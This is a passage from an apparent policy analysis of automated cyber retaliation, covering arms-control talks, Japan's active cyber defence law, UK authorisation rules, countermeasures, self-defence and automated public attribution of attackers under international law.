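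The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, called the result a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. The idea had wide support in the expert group, but the agreed elements leave it out. That ban could matter more for cyber operations than anything now in the text, because an AI agent that works out each step as it goes is hard to predict. The ban would apply to such agents only if the treaty covered cyber tools.

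Governments still have time to settle that question before 2028. The December draft left room for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", so a government could ask for a cyber exclusion like the American one. Another could ask for a sentence stating that cyber tools are covered. Because the group works by consensus, every other party would have to accept either request, and the parties may well find it easiest to agree on a text that doesn't mention cyber tools.

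### Broader commitments on military AI

The wording of the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched, comes closer to covering cyber tools. Its description of AI includes machines that act "digitally" as well as software that runs physical systems, and the declaration also covers uses other than weapons, such as intelligence and decision support. It easily covers an AI agent that plants malware on a foreign server, as well as a military-run agent that publishes evidence about an intruder.

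Governments that endorse the declaration agree to test military AI, give it well-defined uses and have senior officials oversee applications with serious consequences. They also agree to build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments would help against most of the errors possible in automated retaliation. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not require a person to approve each action. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, though China and Russia have not. Its practical measures mostly concern AI, so they may not cover retaliation that follows a fixed rule.

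The international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain have produced similar texts, but the countries that matter most have supported them less over time. The United States endorsed the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. These texts address military AI in general, so they cover cyber tools only by implication, if at all.

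In a 2024 resolution on AI in the military domain, the UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those uses could include cyber operations, but the request creates no rule. The Assembly deals with lethal autonomous weapons in separate resolutions. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's parties to move to negotiations, according to 日本時事新聞. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote shows wide support among governments for rules on these weapons, but the Assembly cannot impose them, and a new protocol would bind only the states that joined it.

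### Article 36 and the review of malware

The strongest existing obligation is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires each party to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China, Japan and Russia are parties. The United States and Türkiye are not, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy.

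Article 36 does not mention software, but it does not limit the review to physical objects. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of international law and cyber operations by a group of independent experts, concluded that parties must review cyber means of warfare. It uses that term for tools meant to injure people or damage objects. On that reading, malware that cuts off electricity needs a review. The need is less certain for malware that only deletes data, because lawyers disagree about whether data is an object, and a beacon would probably not need a review.

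The word "method" may cover more than "weapon". Beacons and detection programs are not weapons, but a military's practice of automatically striking the apparent source of an attack could be a method of warfare. Reviewers would then have to ask how often the whole system hits the wrong party. Sari makes the related point that the Geneva definition might require reviews of equipment that is not a weapon simply because it can feed information to one. He doubts that governments clearly intended this, but such reviews would be welcome for systems that retaliate automatically.

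Article 36 has two large gaps. First, a state could argue that a tool it acquired only for peacetime retaliation is not a means of *warfare*. Second, most states publish nothing about their reviews, and only a minority are known to have a standing procedure for them. An Article 36 review, like the Pentagon's own legal reviews, also takes place before the tool enters service, not before each strike.

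The Geneva talks have not closed these gaps. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, told delegates in March that weapons reviews were already a legal obligation and asked them to make the draft's other safeguards binding too. The December draft said only that states "should" conduct reviews. The final elements appear to use "must", and Türkiye responded by stating for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The stronger wording may therefore change little for countries outside the protocol.

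### Japan's law on active cyber defence

Japan's position in Geneva is cautious. In 2024 its government told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons without any human involvement, and that it preferred effective rules to legally binding ones, according to 日本時事新聞. Japan has also written some of the world's most detailed public rules on entering foreign computers. In May 2025, parliament passed two linked acts, usually called the active cyber defence law, which let the police and the Self-Defense Forces (Japan's military) enter and disable a computer used in a cyberattack, even if the computer is abroad.

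The police have the main role. The head of the National Police Agency designates officers with the necessary skills. If one of these officers finds traffic or a program that is, or appears to be, part of an attack, the officer may act when the need is urgent and leaving it alone risks serious harm to life, health or property. The officer may order the computer's administrator to deal with the problem, or deal with it directly through the network. The law limits the response to what is normally necessary to prevent the harm, such as deleting the attacker's program.

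Two other bodies have to be involved before the officer acts on a foreign server:

- The foreign minister, whom the police must consult. The law requires consultation, not consent. Only officers of the national agency may carry out these operations, and the same rule applies when they have no good reason to think the computer is in Japan.
- An independent commission, which must approve the measure. The prime minister appoints its members with parliament's consent.

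The military needs an order from the prime minister as well. The prime minister can give one when someone abroad attacks important Japanese computers, such as those of essential infrastructure, in an especially organised and planned way, and the military's skills or information are particularly needed. The body that oversees the police must request the military's help or agree to it, and the police and the military then work together. A separate provision lets the military protect its own computers and those of US forces in Japan without the prime minister's order. In both cases the military must follow the same procedure with the foreign minister and the commission.

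The police or the military may act without the commission's approval if there are special reasons why they cannot wait for it. They must notify the commission promptly afterwards, and it can examine what they did and make recommendations. The duty to consult the foreign minister still applies, and the officer must still find that the danger is serious and urgent.

The law allows these measures only when the need is urgent, so officials could widen the exception by claiming in almost any case that there was no time to ask. Whether the commission resists such claims will reveal more about the law than its text does. The law, published in May 2025, required the powers to begin within 18 months, and the government chose 1 October 2026, so there is hardly any practice to judge yet.

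In the case of the stolen files, a Japanese officer would have to decide that the theft threatened serious harm before letting software attack the hospital's server, and such harm is doubtful for most documents. If the theft did threaten serious harm, deleting the intruder's relay program might be lawful, but wiping the server's disk would be hard to defend as normally necessary. The need would also be harder to call urgent once blocking had stopped the theft. The law neither authorises nor restricts publishing the intruder's identity, because that is not one of the measures it covers.

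The law applies regardless of whether malware is a weapon or the software uses AI. The officer must know that the computer is being used in the attack, but not who is behind it. As with HACCS, this avoids the hardest part of attribution. Using the tracing virus that Japan's Defence Ministry was developing in 2012 would now require a legal basis for disabling each machine along the way.

The law does not expressly ban automation. Software could presumably find the server, prepare the deletion and carry it out once the officer and the commission had agreed. One approval might also cover many machines in the same botnet, so each would get less attention. But the law gives the decision to a designated person who has recognised a particular danger, and an officer who switched on a system months before an attack could hardly have recognised that attack.

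The same legislation requires automation for another task. It lets the government collect some communications data to look for attacks, but software must first pick out technical details, such as addresses and commands, so that officials do not read the content of people's messages. This power is due to begin by November 2027. Parliament evidently trusted software to sort traffic because human review would be more intrusive, but wanted people to decide when to enter someone else's computer.

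The law regulates the operation but has no public counterpart to the American directive's requirements for realistic testing. The commission can ask whether disabling a server is necessary, but its members may not know that the deletion command crashes some machines. To prevent both unnecessary operations and malfunctions, a state would need rules for the tool as well as for its use.

### The United Kingdom

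Britain has separate rules for AI and for cyber operations, and neither set prohibits automated retaliation outright. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the system as it works or setting its limits beforehand, so pre-authorisation can be enough. The ministry's detailed 2024 rules, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, apply to AI across its work, not only to weapons. They do not generally exclude cyber tools, so by implication they cover those that use AI.

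The National Cyber Force, which combines military and intelligence staff, carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), it promised that its operations would be accountable, precise and calibrated, and described approval by ministers. The law permits broader authorisations than that promise suggests. When the force relies on the powers of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, a minister can authorise acts abroad under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994. The authorisation may cover a particular act, a whole operation or acts "of a description" that it specifies.

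The last of these looks much like pre-authorisation. A minister could perhaps approve disabling any server that meets certain conditions and let software decide which servers meet them. But the minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary and that their consequences will be reasonable, which would be difficult to show if the software often picked the wrong server. There is no public evidence that any minister has used the section this way. Still, unlike Japan's law, the British statute does not name the official who must recognise the danger.

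### China and Russia

China and Russia have published much less. In Geneva, both have described autonomous weapons in ways that would exclude most malware. In a 2018 paper, China listed five basic features of such weapons, including a lethal payload, no human involvement from start to finish and no way to stop the weapon once started. Malware carries no lethal payload in the usual sense, and a designer could avoid the description by adding an off switch. Russia has defined these weapons as unmanned "technical means" other than ordnance that carry out missions without an operator. That phrase suggests vehicles and other machines, though one could stretch it to include software.

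Recent statements by China and Russia are more about the process than cyber tools. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, China welcomed the expert group's report and supported further rules by consensus. Russia said that existing law applied to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form that control took. A government could meet that standard by approving a retaliatory system once, without ever reviewing its individual strikes.

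Neither country has published a rule on who, if anyone, must approve an automated cyber response. They may have secret rules, as the United States does. Both must review new weapons as parties to Additional Protocol I, but neither has made public how it applies that duty to malware.

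## Malware as an automatic response under international law

Even when the right official has approved a cyber operation under national rules, international law determines whether the state may carry it out. No treaty deals with software that sends malware back at an attacker, so lawyers apply older, general rules. A state could rely on one of four grounds. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop breaching international law. Necessity can excuse an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave danger. Self-defence permits force against an armed attack. During a war, malware may also be an ordinary attack on the enemy or, much more rarely, a reprisal.

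### Whether an intrusion breaks the law

A state needs none of these grounds if its malware breaks no rule of international law, but governments disagree about when an intrusion breaks one. In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said that international law has no specific rule against violating another state's sovereignty through its computer networks. On that view, an intrusion is unlawful only if it breaks another rule, such as the ban on coercing a state in its own affairs. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, found that no other state had publicly agreed, although the Pentagon's general counsel had shown some sympathy. Austria, the Czech Republic, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland held that cyber operations can violate sovereignty. The same position appears in NATO's 2020 doctrine, though Britain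 entered a reservation.

The British view helps a state that wants to strike back, because deleting a relay program from a hospital's server coerces nobody. But it makes the original theft harder to call a breach, and a state can take countermeasures only against a breach. The theft may have been lawful even under other views. Stroppa, in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, reports that most scholars consider peacetime cyber espionage lawful, although states tend to treat it as a violation of sovereignty. If the scholars are right, a military that wiped a foreign disk in response to the theft of its files could be committing the first breach of international law.

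### Breach, purpose and the problem with punishment

Countermeasures have long been part of international law, but Schmitt and Watts (2021) observe in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures* that they became central to discussions among states only when cyber operations arrived, because they seemed to offer a legal basis for hacking back. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of 34 legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54 of its *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*.

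Although the articles are not a treaty, *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias, 2024) finds that most states accept countermeasures as part of customary law, the binding rules that grow out of states' general practice, while disputing some of the conditions. Brazil, however, questioned whether the rules on countermeasures are customary law in a 2021 statement collected by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Tallinn.

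Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against another state that has already breached an obligation towards it. Software can detect an intrusion, but it can't easily establish that the intrusion was unlawful or that a state is legally responsible. A state is responsible if, for example, one of its own agencies carried out the attack, or if the hackers acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Finland has pointed out that countermeasures should normally be taken during an attack, but attribution may be possible only afterwards. Dias finds this concern understandable but insists that attribution must still come first.

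Officials can do some of this work in advance by establishing that a particular state is running a campaign of attacks. They may then be able to treat the next attack as part of the same continuing breach. But the software would still have to link the new attack to the campaign, and an attacker could exploit that step with forged evidence, like the copied header in Olympic Destroyer.

The requirement of a prior breach also limits what a military can prepare. To strike a well-defended network within seconds, it would usually need to have broken in already. One state's position in the CCDCOE collection is that the law of state responsibility cannot justify placing "logic bombs" (dormant code that does damage when triggered) in another state's networks before that state has committed a breach. A military can write and approve a response on its own computers, but it would need another legal basis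 to install it on anyone else's.

A countermeasure must aim to make the responsible state stop its breach or repair the damage, not to punish it. The International Law Commission describes countermeasures as a form of self-help that is open to abuse, especially where one state is much stronger than the other. The state that takes them is also judging its own case. Because countermeasures must aim at compliance, the target can end them by complying, which would give a state bent on punishment no reason to stop. Software that wipes an attacker's disks as punishment therefore does not meet this requirement, and neither does a strike meant only to frighten other states.

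The law is less clear on deterring the same state from attacking again. A state that commits a breach may have to guarantee that it won't do so again, but Dias notes doubts about whether other states can use countermeasures to enforce that duty.

An officer can set a lawful purpose beforehand, but that purpose must still be achievable when the software acts. Once a theft has ended, the main remaining aim is reparation, and malware that works in secret can hardly persuade a government to pay. During an attack, disabling the attacker's server may stop the breach without persuading anyone. Dias argues that this can still count as inducing compliance, because direct action is sometimes the only way to obtain compliance. This reading is sensible, and automated countermeasures depend on it, because a program that shut down the attacking server would not be a countermeasure if inducement required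 a government to change its mind.

### Demands, notice and urgency

Article 52 requires a state to call on the responsible state to stop the breach or repair the damage before taking countermeasures. It must also give notice of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. A state may skip the notice and the offer if it needs urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights, but the text makes no such exception for the call to stop. The commission's example of urgency is a responsible state that might withdraw its money from foreign banks before anyone could freeze it.

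Dias lists Costa Rica, Italy, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States as states that would nevertheless waive the call in exceptional cases. The UK government argues that prior notice could reveal highly sensitive capabilities and make the countermeasures less effective, but adds that acting without notice must be necessary and proportionate. France, Israel, the Netherlands and several Nordic countries have explicitly waived only the notice in urgent cases. Dias thinks the call should remain compulsory because it is easy to make. It needs no special form, and a government can rely on an earlier public condemnation of a recurring breach.

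If Dias is right, officials facing a known opponent can issue the required demand in advance. They could publicly call on the state to end its campaign, then let software respond to the next attack. The software could also send the demand itself, but a message that arrived one second before the malware would be little more than a formality. The commission wants the other state to have some opportunity to respond, even a brief one.

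Urgency is harder to determine in advance. Software can measure how quickly files are leaving a network, but a rule that treated every alarm as urgent would make the exception the normal procedure. Stroppa concludes that a state can invoke urgency only on the facts of the particular case. In the hospital case, once the software had blocked the connection, the next step could presumably wait until the officer woke up.

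### Proportionality, reversal and ending

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, considering the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. Judges have not set a formula for this. In a 1978 case, France had stopped an American airline from switching to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The response was economically harsher, but the tribunal did not find it clearly disproportionate, partly because of the principle at stake for American aviation policy. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had acted disproportionately when it diverted the Danube in response to Hungary's breach of a treaty, because the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

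A program that compared the number of files stolen with the number of computers disabled would leave out most of what mattered in those cases. An officer can still limit what the malware does in advance, for instance by allowing it to pause a program but never to delete data, though the harm also depends on what the computer is used for. Dias recommends extra precaution with cyber countermeasures because they can easily spread to unintended targets.

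Reversibility is the condition engineers can do most about. A state that can choose between effective measures should pick one that allows it to resume its obligations afterwards. Malware could lock a file instead of wiping it, and the software could check that the key works before locking the file. The duty applies only "as far as possible", because some effects are permanent. Locking a hospital's records for an hour is technically reversible, but a patient who needed treatment during that hour might not recover.

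Countermeasures must end once the responsible state has stopped the breach and made reparation. A state must also suspend them if the breach has stopped and a court with power to bind both sides is considering the dispute. Software can detect that an attack has stopped, and a timer can switch off the response, but neither shows whether the other government has agreed to pay compensation. A person must therefore be able to call the malware off, which could easily be impossible if it spreads by itself, as Welchia did.

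This table divides the work between software and people:

| Condition | What software can do | What a person can settle in advance | What needs judgment at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior breach by the target state | Detect an attack and compare tools | Which state is behind a known campaign, and why it is unlawful | Whether the new attack belongs to that campaign |
| Purpose of inducing compliance | Follow the approved aim | The aim | Whether the response can still achieve it |
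| Call to stop | Send a message | A public demand to a known opponent | Whether that demand covers the new attack |
| Notice and offer to negotiate | Send a message | The wording | Whether the circumstances justify skipping them |
| Urgent exception | Measure how fast losses are growing | Examples of urgent cases | Whether waiting would sacrifice the state's rights |
| Proportionality | Enforce a fixed limit | A ceiling on the effects | Whether the likely harm fits the injury |
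| Reversibility where possible | Test the means of reversal | The choice of a reversible tool | Whether reversal would really undo the harm |
| Ending | Detect that an attack has stopped; run a timer | An expiry time | Whether the other state has complied |

Article 50 also prohibits countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force, violate fundamental human rights or interfere with diplomatic archives, whatever breach the other side has committed. An officer can exclude destructive tools and a list of known embassy networks beforehand, but the software would still have to recognise an embassy server that was not on the list.

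Article 54 does not settle what states other than the injured one may do. Dias finds growing support for letting them act against serious breaches of obligations owed to all states, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but not yet enough to establish a right. A military that set its software to retaliate whenever an ally was attacked would therefore have a weak legal basis, although it could help the ally take its own countermeasures.

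### The rights of the hospital's country

If a foreign intelligence service was responsible for stealing the military's files, and the theft breached international law, the legality of planting malware on the hospital's server depends heavily on where the server is. A countermeasure excuses a breach only towards the responsible state. If the hospital is in that state, then under Dias's analysis a countermeasure may affect a private computer that the state is using for its attack. The defender would still have to respect human rights, including the rights to life and health, although lawyers disagree about how far those obligations apply to acts abroad.

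If the hospital is in a third country, the spying state's breach does not excuse a violation of that country's sovereignty. The International Law Commission accepts that countermeasures can have side effects on outsiders, as when a state suspends a trade agreement and foreign companies may go bankrupt with no legal complaint. But planting malware directly on a server in a third country is hardly a side effect.

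The hospital's country does not become responsible for the theft merely because the files passed through it. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), the predecessor of *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, says that routing an operation through a state is not enough to attribute it to that state. The country might breach a duty of its own if it knew about the hijacked server and did nothing, but its government probably doesn't know at three in the morning. A call for help would give it the chance to act or to consent to the defender acting. Allies could also consent in advance to specified kinds of clean-up on each other's networks, which would be a much firmer basis for automatic action than countermeasures.

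The strike on the hospital's server therefore probably fails as a countermeasure. The intrusion may have been lawful espionage, the attribution rests on a partial match between hacking tools, and blocking the intrusion has removed the urgency. On the view most states have taken, the strike also violates the rights of a third country if the server is located there.

An automated countermeasure could still be lawful. For example, a state might repeatedly flood another country's tax office with traffic from 12 known servers on its own territory. The victim establishes who is responsible, publicly demands an end to the attacks and warns that it will respond. An officer then approves software that pauses the flooding program on those servers when the next wave begins and releases it when the wave ends. This software is far narrower than MonsterMind, because people have settled almost every condition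 in advance and it only has to confirm that the traffic really comes from the listed servers.

### Necessity

Necessity looks better suited to relays because it does not require a breach or an identified attacker. Under Article 25 of the commission's articles, a state may disregard an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. It may not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it harms, and it cannot rely on necessity if it contributed to the danger.

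The theft of ordinary military files would rarely meet this standard. A stronger case would be a hijacked server about to send a shutdown command to a national power grid. Even then, if the grid's operators could block the command, disabling the server would not be the only way to prevent the damage. If the server also ran a hospital's systems, the defender would have to weigh its own electricity supply against another country's medical care.

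Stroppa accepts that necessity requires less proof than the law of countermeasures, but still doubts that a state could delegate the decision to software. France's published position supports this view by treating necessity as a political decision for each case, which rules out invoking it systematically. A state could list its essential interests beforehand, but software would have difficulty assessing whether a danger was grave enough or how much a response would harm another country. A state whose own automated strikes had provoked the attack might also have contributed to the danger, and so be unable to invoke necessity.

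### Self-defence against an armed attack

Self-defence is a state's main legal ground for using force without the Security Council's approval. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows it in response to an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice distinguishes from lesser uses of force by its scale and effects. Tallinn Manual 2.0 reports agreement among its experts that a cyber operation that kills people or causes significant destruction can qualify, but that espionage and data theft do not. Self-defence therefore cannot justify any strike in the hospital case.

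States disagree about whether attacks that cause severe disruption without physical damage justify self-defence. Estonia, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain have tied the threshold to death, injury, damage or destruction. France, Norway and Singapore would include some severe attacks on critical infrastructure. The United States goes furthest, claiming that self-defence may apply to any illegal use of force. A government can choose one of these thresholds in advance, but software that monitors only network traffic cannot detect whether a power cut has killed anyone.

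A response must also be necessary, proportionate and reasonably prompt. The victim has a reasonable time to respond and does not have to strike within seconds, so software's speed is an advantage only if a faster strike would prevent further damage. A mistaken strike would itself be an unlawful use of force if it was destructive enough.

Relays also complicate the use of force across borders. Most of the Tallinn experts would allow force against attackers in another country if its government was unable or unwilling to stop them, while a minority would require that country's consent or Security Council approval. Under either view, someone would normally have to contact the government first, because a log from a hijacked server does not show what that government is willing to do.

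### Attack and reprisal within a war

Once two states are at war, neither needs a prior breach by the other to send malware against its military. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on military objectives, subject to the rules on distinguishing them from civilian objects, avoiding excessive civilian harm and taking precautions. This makes pre-authorisation easier to justify. For example, a commander could approve malware against a known enemy air-defence network and let software determine when to launch it.

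Hospitals have special protection, which they lose only if somebody uses them to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning has been ignored. Software that responded to an intrusion by attacking a hospital's server would give no such warning. If an intruder had hijacked the server without the hospital noticing, it would also be hard to blame the hospital. If the hospital were in a neutral country, an attack would also raise the problem of that country's neutrality.

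A belligerent reprisal is an act that would normally violate the law of armed conflict, taken to make the enemy stop its own violations. Treaties prohibit reprisals against many protected people and objects, including the wounded and medical units. Where reprisals are still lawful, they must be a last resort and be decided at the highest level of government, according to the ICRC's study of customary law. A system that launched a reprisal whenever it detected a violation could hardly meet either condition. A state also could not justify a reprisal against protected people as a peacetime countermeasure, because Article 50 of the Articles on State Responsibility preserves the ban on such reprisals.

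### The debate over autonomous cyber tools

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), published by CCDCOE, brought together the first sustained work on how international law applies to autonomous software. Schmitt's article came out of the same project. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* later took up similar questions because Australia is investing in such tools. Stroppa found that governments had not said how autonomy affects their legal positions, so the debate rests mostly on scholars' reasoning.

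Schmitt and Stroppa agree that existing law applies to autonomous tools. Schmitt argues that autonomy can complicate the facts but does not change the legal test for whether a state is responsible. Stroppa concludes that current tools cannot themselves assess a breach, attribute it and calibrate a response, and that states should therefore confine them to retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as slowing an intruder down or watching one through a honeypot.

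Stroppa argues that programmers cannot encode qualitative assessments, but this part of the argument is dated, because a modern language model can easily weigh mixed evidence and write a plausible analysis of proportionality. The problem now is that the analysis may be wrong, since models sometimes invent evidence. Even a reliable model would often lack the necessary facts, such as what a distant server does or what two governments have told each other privately.

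Stroppa also requires more of the software than the law does. The conditions bind the state, which can meet many of them through decisions that people make beforehand. Stroppa's conclusion is convincing for a system that can choose its own targets and methods, but too broad for one that pauses a known program on 12 listed servers.

One of Stroppa's proposed alternatives may itself be unlawful. Under this proposal, software would break into an adversary's network and leave the access unused until officials decided what to do. Stroppa treats this as retorsion, but a government that regards any intrusion as a violation of sovereignty would call it a breach of international law.

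### Responsibility for mistakes

A state's armed forces are an organ of the state, so their operations are legally the state's own acts. Schmitt applies this rule to a military unit that uses an autonomous tool, whether or not the unit foresaw, or could have foreseen, the consequences. The operation is attributable to the state even if no human decided on the particular strike, but the state is responsible only if it also breached an obligation.

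An honest mistake does not generally excuse a countermeasure either. The International Law Commission says that a state which relies on its own assessment acts "at its own risk" and may be responsible if that assessment was wrong. The tribunal in the 1978 aviation case remarked that each state establishes its own legal situation for itself, but the commission rejects the reading that a sincere belief is enough, because the tribunal went on to find that France had actually broken the agreement. Dias notes suggestions that good faith might reduce a state's responsibility without removing it.

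A government would find it harder to claim good faith for an automated system with a known error rate. An officer who misreads one confusing attack may have made an understandable mistake, but a government that switched on the better detector in the invented example would know in advance that about a quarter of its strikes would hit the wrong party. It would owe reparation for each resulting breach, and the argument that nobody intended to hit a hospital would be a weak defence.

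The commander's personal responsibility is separate from the state's. A state can be responsible without anyone being at fault, but a war crime requires a guilty state of mind. The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It fits software poorly because a program cannot commit a crime as a soldier can. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) discuss this problem in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*.

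It seems more promising to examine the commander's decision to switch the system on, including what the tests had shown and which limits were in place. A commander who knowingly released indiscriminate malware in a war could be guilty of a war crime. The law of war crimes does not normally apply in peacetime. If the software then struck a hospital by mistake, the state could owe compensation, but the officer who activated it might face, at most, prosecution under national law or military discipline.

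## Public disclosure as an automatic response

A state that could not lawfully send malware back at an attacker can often still publish what it knows about the attack, and this can harm the attacker. Once antivirus companies can recognise a group's malware, the group has to rebuild it. Spies whose names and photographs are public cannot easily travel, and a friendly country may expel the diplomats of a government exposed for spying on it. Software could start to inflict this harm within seconds of detecting an intrusion, which would be automated retaliation even if no code left the defender's network.

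### Five forms of disclosure

Naming the responsible state is an accusation that depends on the last and hardest step of attribution. A defender can release malware samples without accusing anyone, so that others can recognise and block the attacker's tools. It can also expose the operators by publishing their names, photographs or unit, but a mistake then harms an individual. Finally, it can leak documents stolen from the other side's computers. Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence conducts such "hack and leak" operations, according to the UK government.

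Any of this material can be set to publish automatically unless someone stops it. In the hospital case, the software could draft an accusation at 3:00 a.m. and publish it at 3:30 unless the officer cancelled it. The officer would have a chance to review the accusation, but if he or she were asleep, it would go out unreviewed. Requiring the officer's approval would ensure human review before publication. Another version, often called a dead man's switch, publishes when its owner stops checking in, so a broken phone could set it off.

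### A poor fit for weapons rules

Software that publishes accusations would stay outside Directive 3000.09 even without the cyber exclusion, and better drafting would not easily fix this. Unlike malware, which damages a machine directly, an accusation does harm only through what its readers do, such as cancelling a contract or recalling an ambassador. Engineers can test malware on a copy of the target network, but they have no comparable way to test how a foreign government would react to an accusation. A rule broad enough to cover every harmful publication would also apply to the Pentagon's press office.

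Malware samples are the disclosures closest to weapons, but even for them a reviewer would have to judge what strangers might do with the file, and that depends little on why the military published it.

### Retorsion and its limits

Publicly blaming a state for a cyberattack is a standard example of retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful and so does not have to meet the conditions for countermeasures. According to one government position in EU Cyber Direct's *Charting of national attribution policies*, a state "acts as its own judge of the facts" when it attributes an operation. A UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations, and that traffic from a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. This guidance is not binding, but using software to accuse the hospital's country because of the server's address would be inconsistent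 with both points.

Publication stops being retorsion when it breaks a legal duty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people against arbitrary interference with their privacy and unlawful attacks on their reputation. A general's role in a hacking campaign is much easier to publish lawfully than a junior technician's home address. Governments disagree about whether the covenant binds a state in its treatment of people outside its territory, and the United States has long denied that it does.

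Secrecy rules can also restrict disclosure. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes embassy archives inviolable, so a government that stole and published another country's embassy files would probably breach it. The publishing government's own secrecy laws also apply, as do its promises to allies that shared intelligence in confidence.

The non-intervention rule forbids one state to coerce another on matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as who governs it. A leak timed to swing an election might break this rule, though lawyers still disagree about whether Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 was coercive. A threat to publish unless an unlawful cyberattack stops is easier to defend, because no state is entitled to continue such an attack. But a threat meant to change another state's foreign policy would look much more like coercion.

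| Form | What the public learns | Usual legal position | Danger if software acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a state | Whom the defender blames | Retorsion | Forged evidence produces a false accusation |
| Releasing malware samples | The attacker's tools | Retorsion | A sample may contain a victim's passwords |
| Exposing operators | Names, photographs, units | Retorsion for official roles, doubtful for private details | An innocent person is named |
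| Leaking stolen documents | The other side's files | Often doubtful | Nobody has read the files first |
| Release unless stopped | Any of the above | Depends on the content and any threat | Silence counts as approval |

Publishing a malware sample can expose the victim as well as the attacker. Olympic Destroyer, for example, contained stolen login details for the Winter Games' own network, so publishing the file unedited would have revealed them.

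### How Cyber Command released malware

In 2018, the Cyber National Mission Force, a unit of US Cyber Command, collected Russian malware while helping Ukraine, Montenegro and North Macedonia search their networks. Its commander, Timothy Haugh, wanted to show the public how the force was protecting that year's midterm elections. According to The Record's *As Cyber Command evolves, its novel malware alert system fades away*, a Marine major, Jason Kikta, suggested putting the malware online. About a week later, on the day before the election, the force uploaded its first sample to VirusTotal, a Google-owned site where researchers share suspicious files. In *New CNMF initiative shares malware samples with cybersecurity industry* (2018), U.S. Cyber Command said the force would share the samples likely to improve global cybersecurity the most.

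Internal documents that Vice obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show a second purpose. One lists "Impose cost" under "Desired Effects", so the releases were meant partly as retaliation, but people reviewed each one. Analysts first judged whether a sample was unique and suitable, and the team nominating it had to possess the malware. Classified samples went through the ordinary declassification process. The sample then went to the command's operations centre and several other bodies, whose names are redacted, before a public affairs officer helped to announce it.

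The command often left the accusation to others. One document predicted that "Public researchers will attribute malware". Relying on these researchers let the command avoid revealing its own evidence, but it could not control whom they blamed. Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Vice that the Pentagon was using private researchers for offensive purposes and practically inviting its adversaries to do the same.

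A July 2019 release shows how much coordination disclosure could take. CyberScoop's *Why Cyber Command’s latest warning is a win* reports that the Department of Homeland Security told an association of security companies on 1 July to expect malware samples the next day. Researchers later linked the files to Iran. The department asked the companies not to circulate them before 1 p.m., and Cyber Command posted them at about 3 p.m. Officials also asked the companies to report whether attackers kept using the files afterwards. An automated system would need a similar check to determine whether publication had worked.

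By 2024, the force had not posted a sample publicly for almost two years. Officials told The Record that they were still uploading malware without posting about it publicly, and that they shared more detail privately with over 60 partners. Private sharing can stop malware from working without openly accusing the attacker's government. But one former member worried that the force would lose the public trust its open releases had built.

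### The July 2026 attribution and what officials weigh

On 13 July 2026, Britain and the European Union blamed Centre 16, the signals intelligence unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), for an attempted attack on Poland's energy grid. According to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the attack failed but could have left 500,000 people without electricity in midwinter. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that the allies also accused the unit of trying to sabotage Polish water treatment plants.

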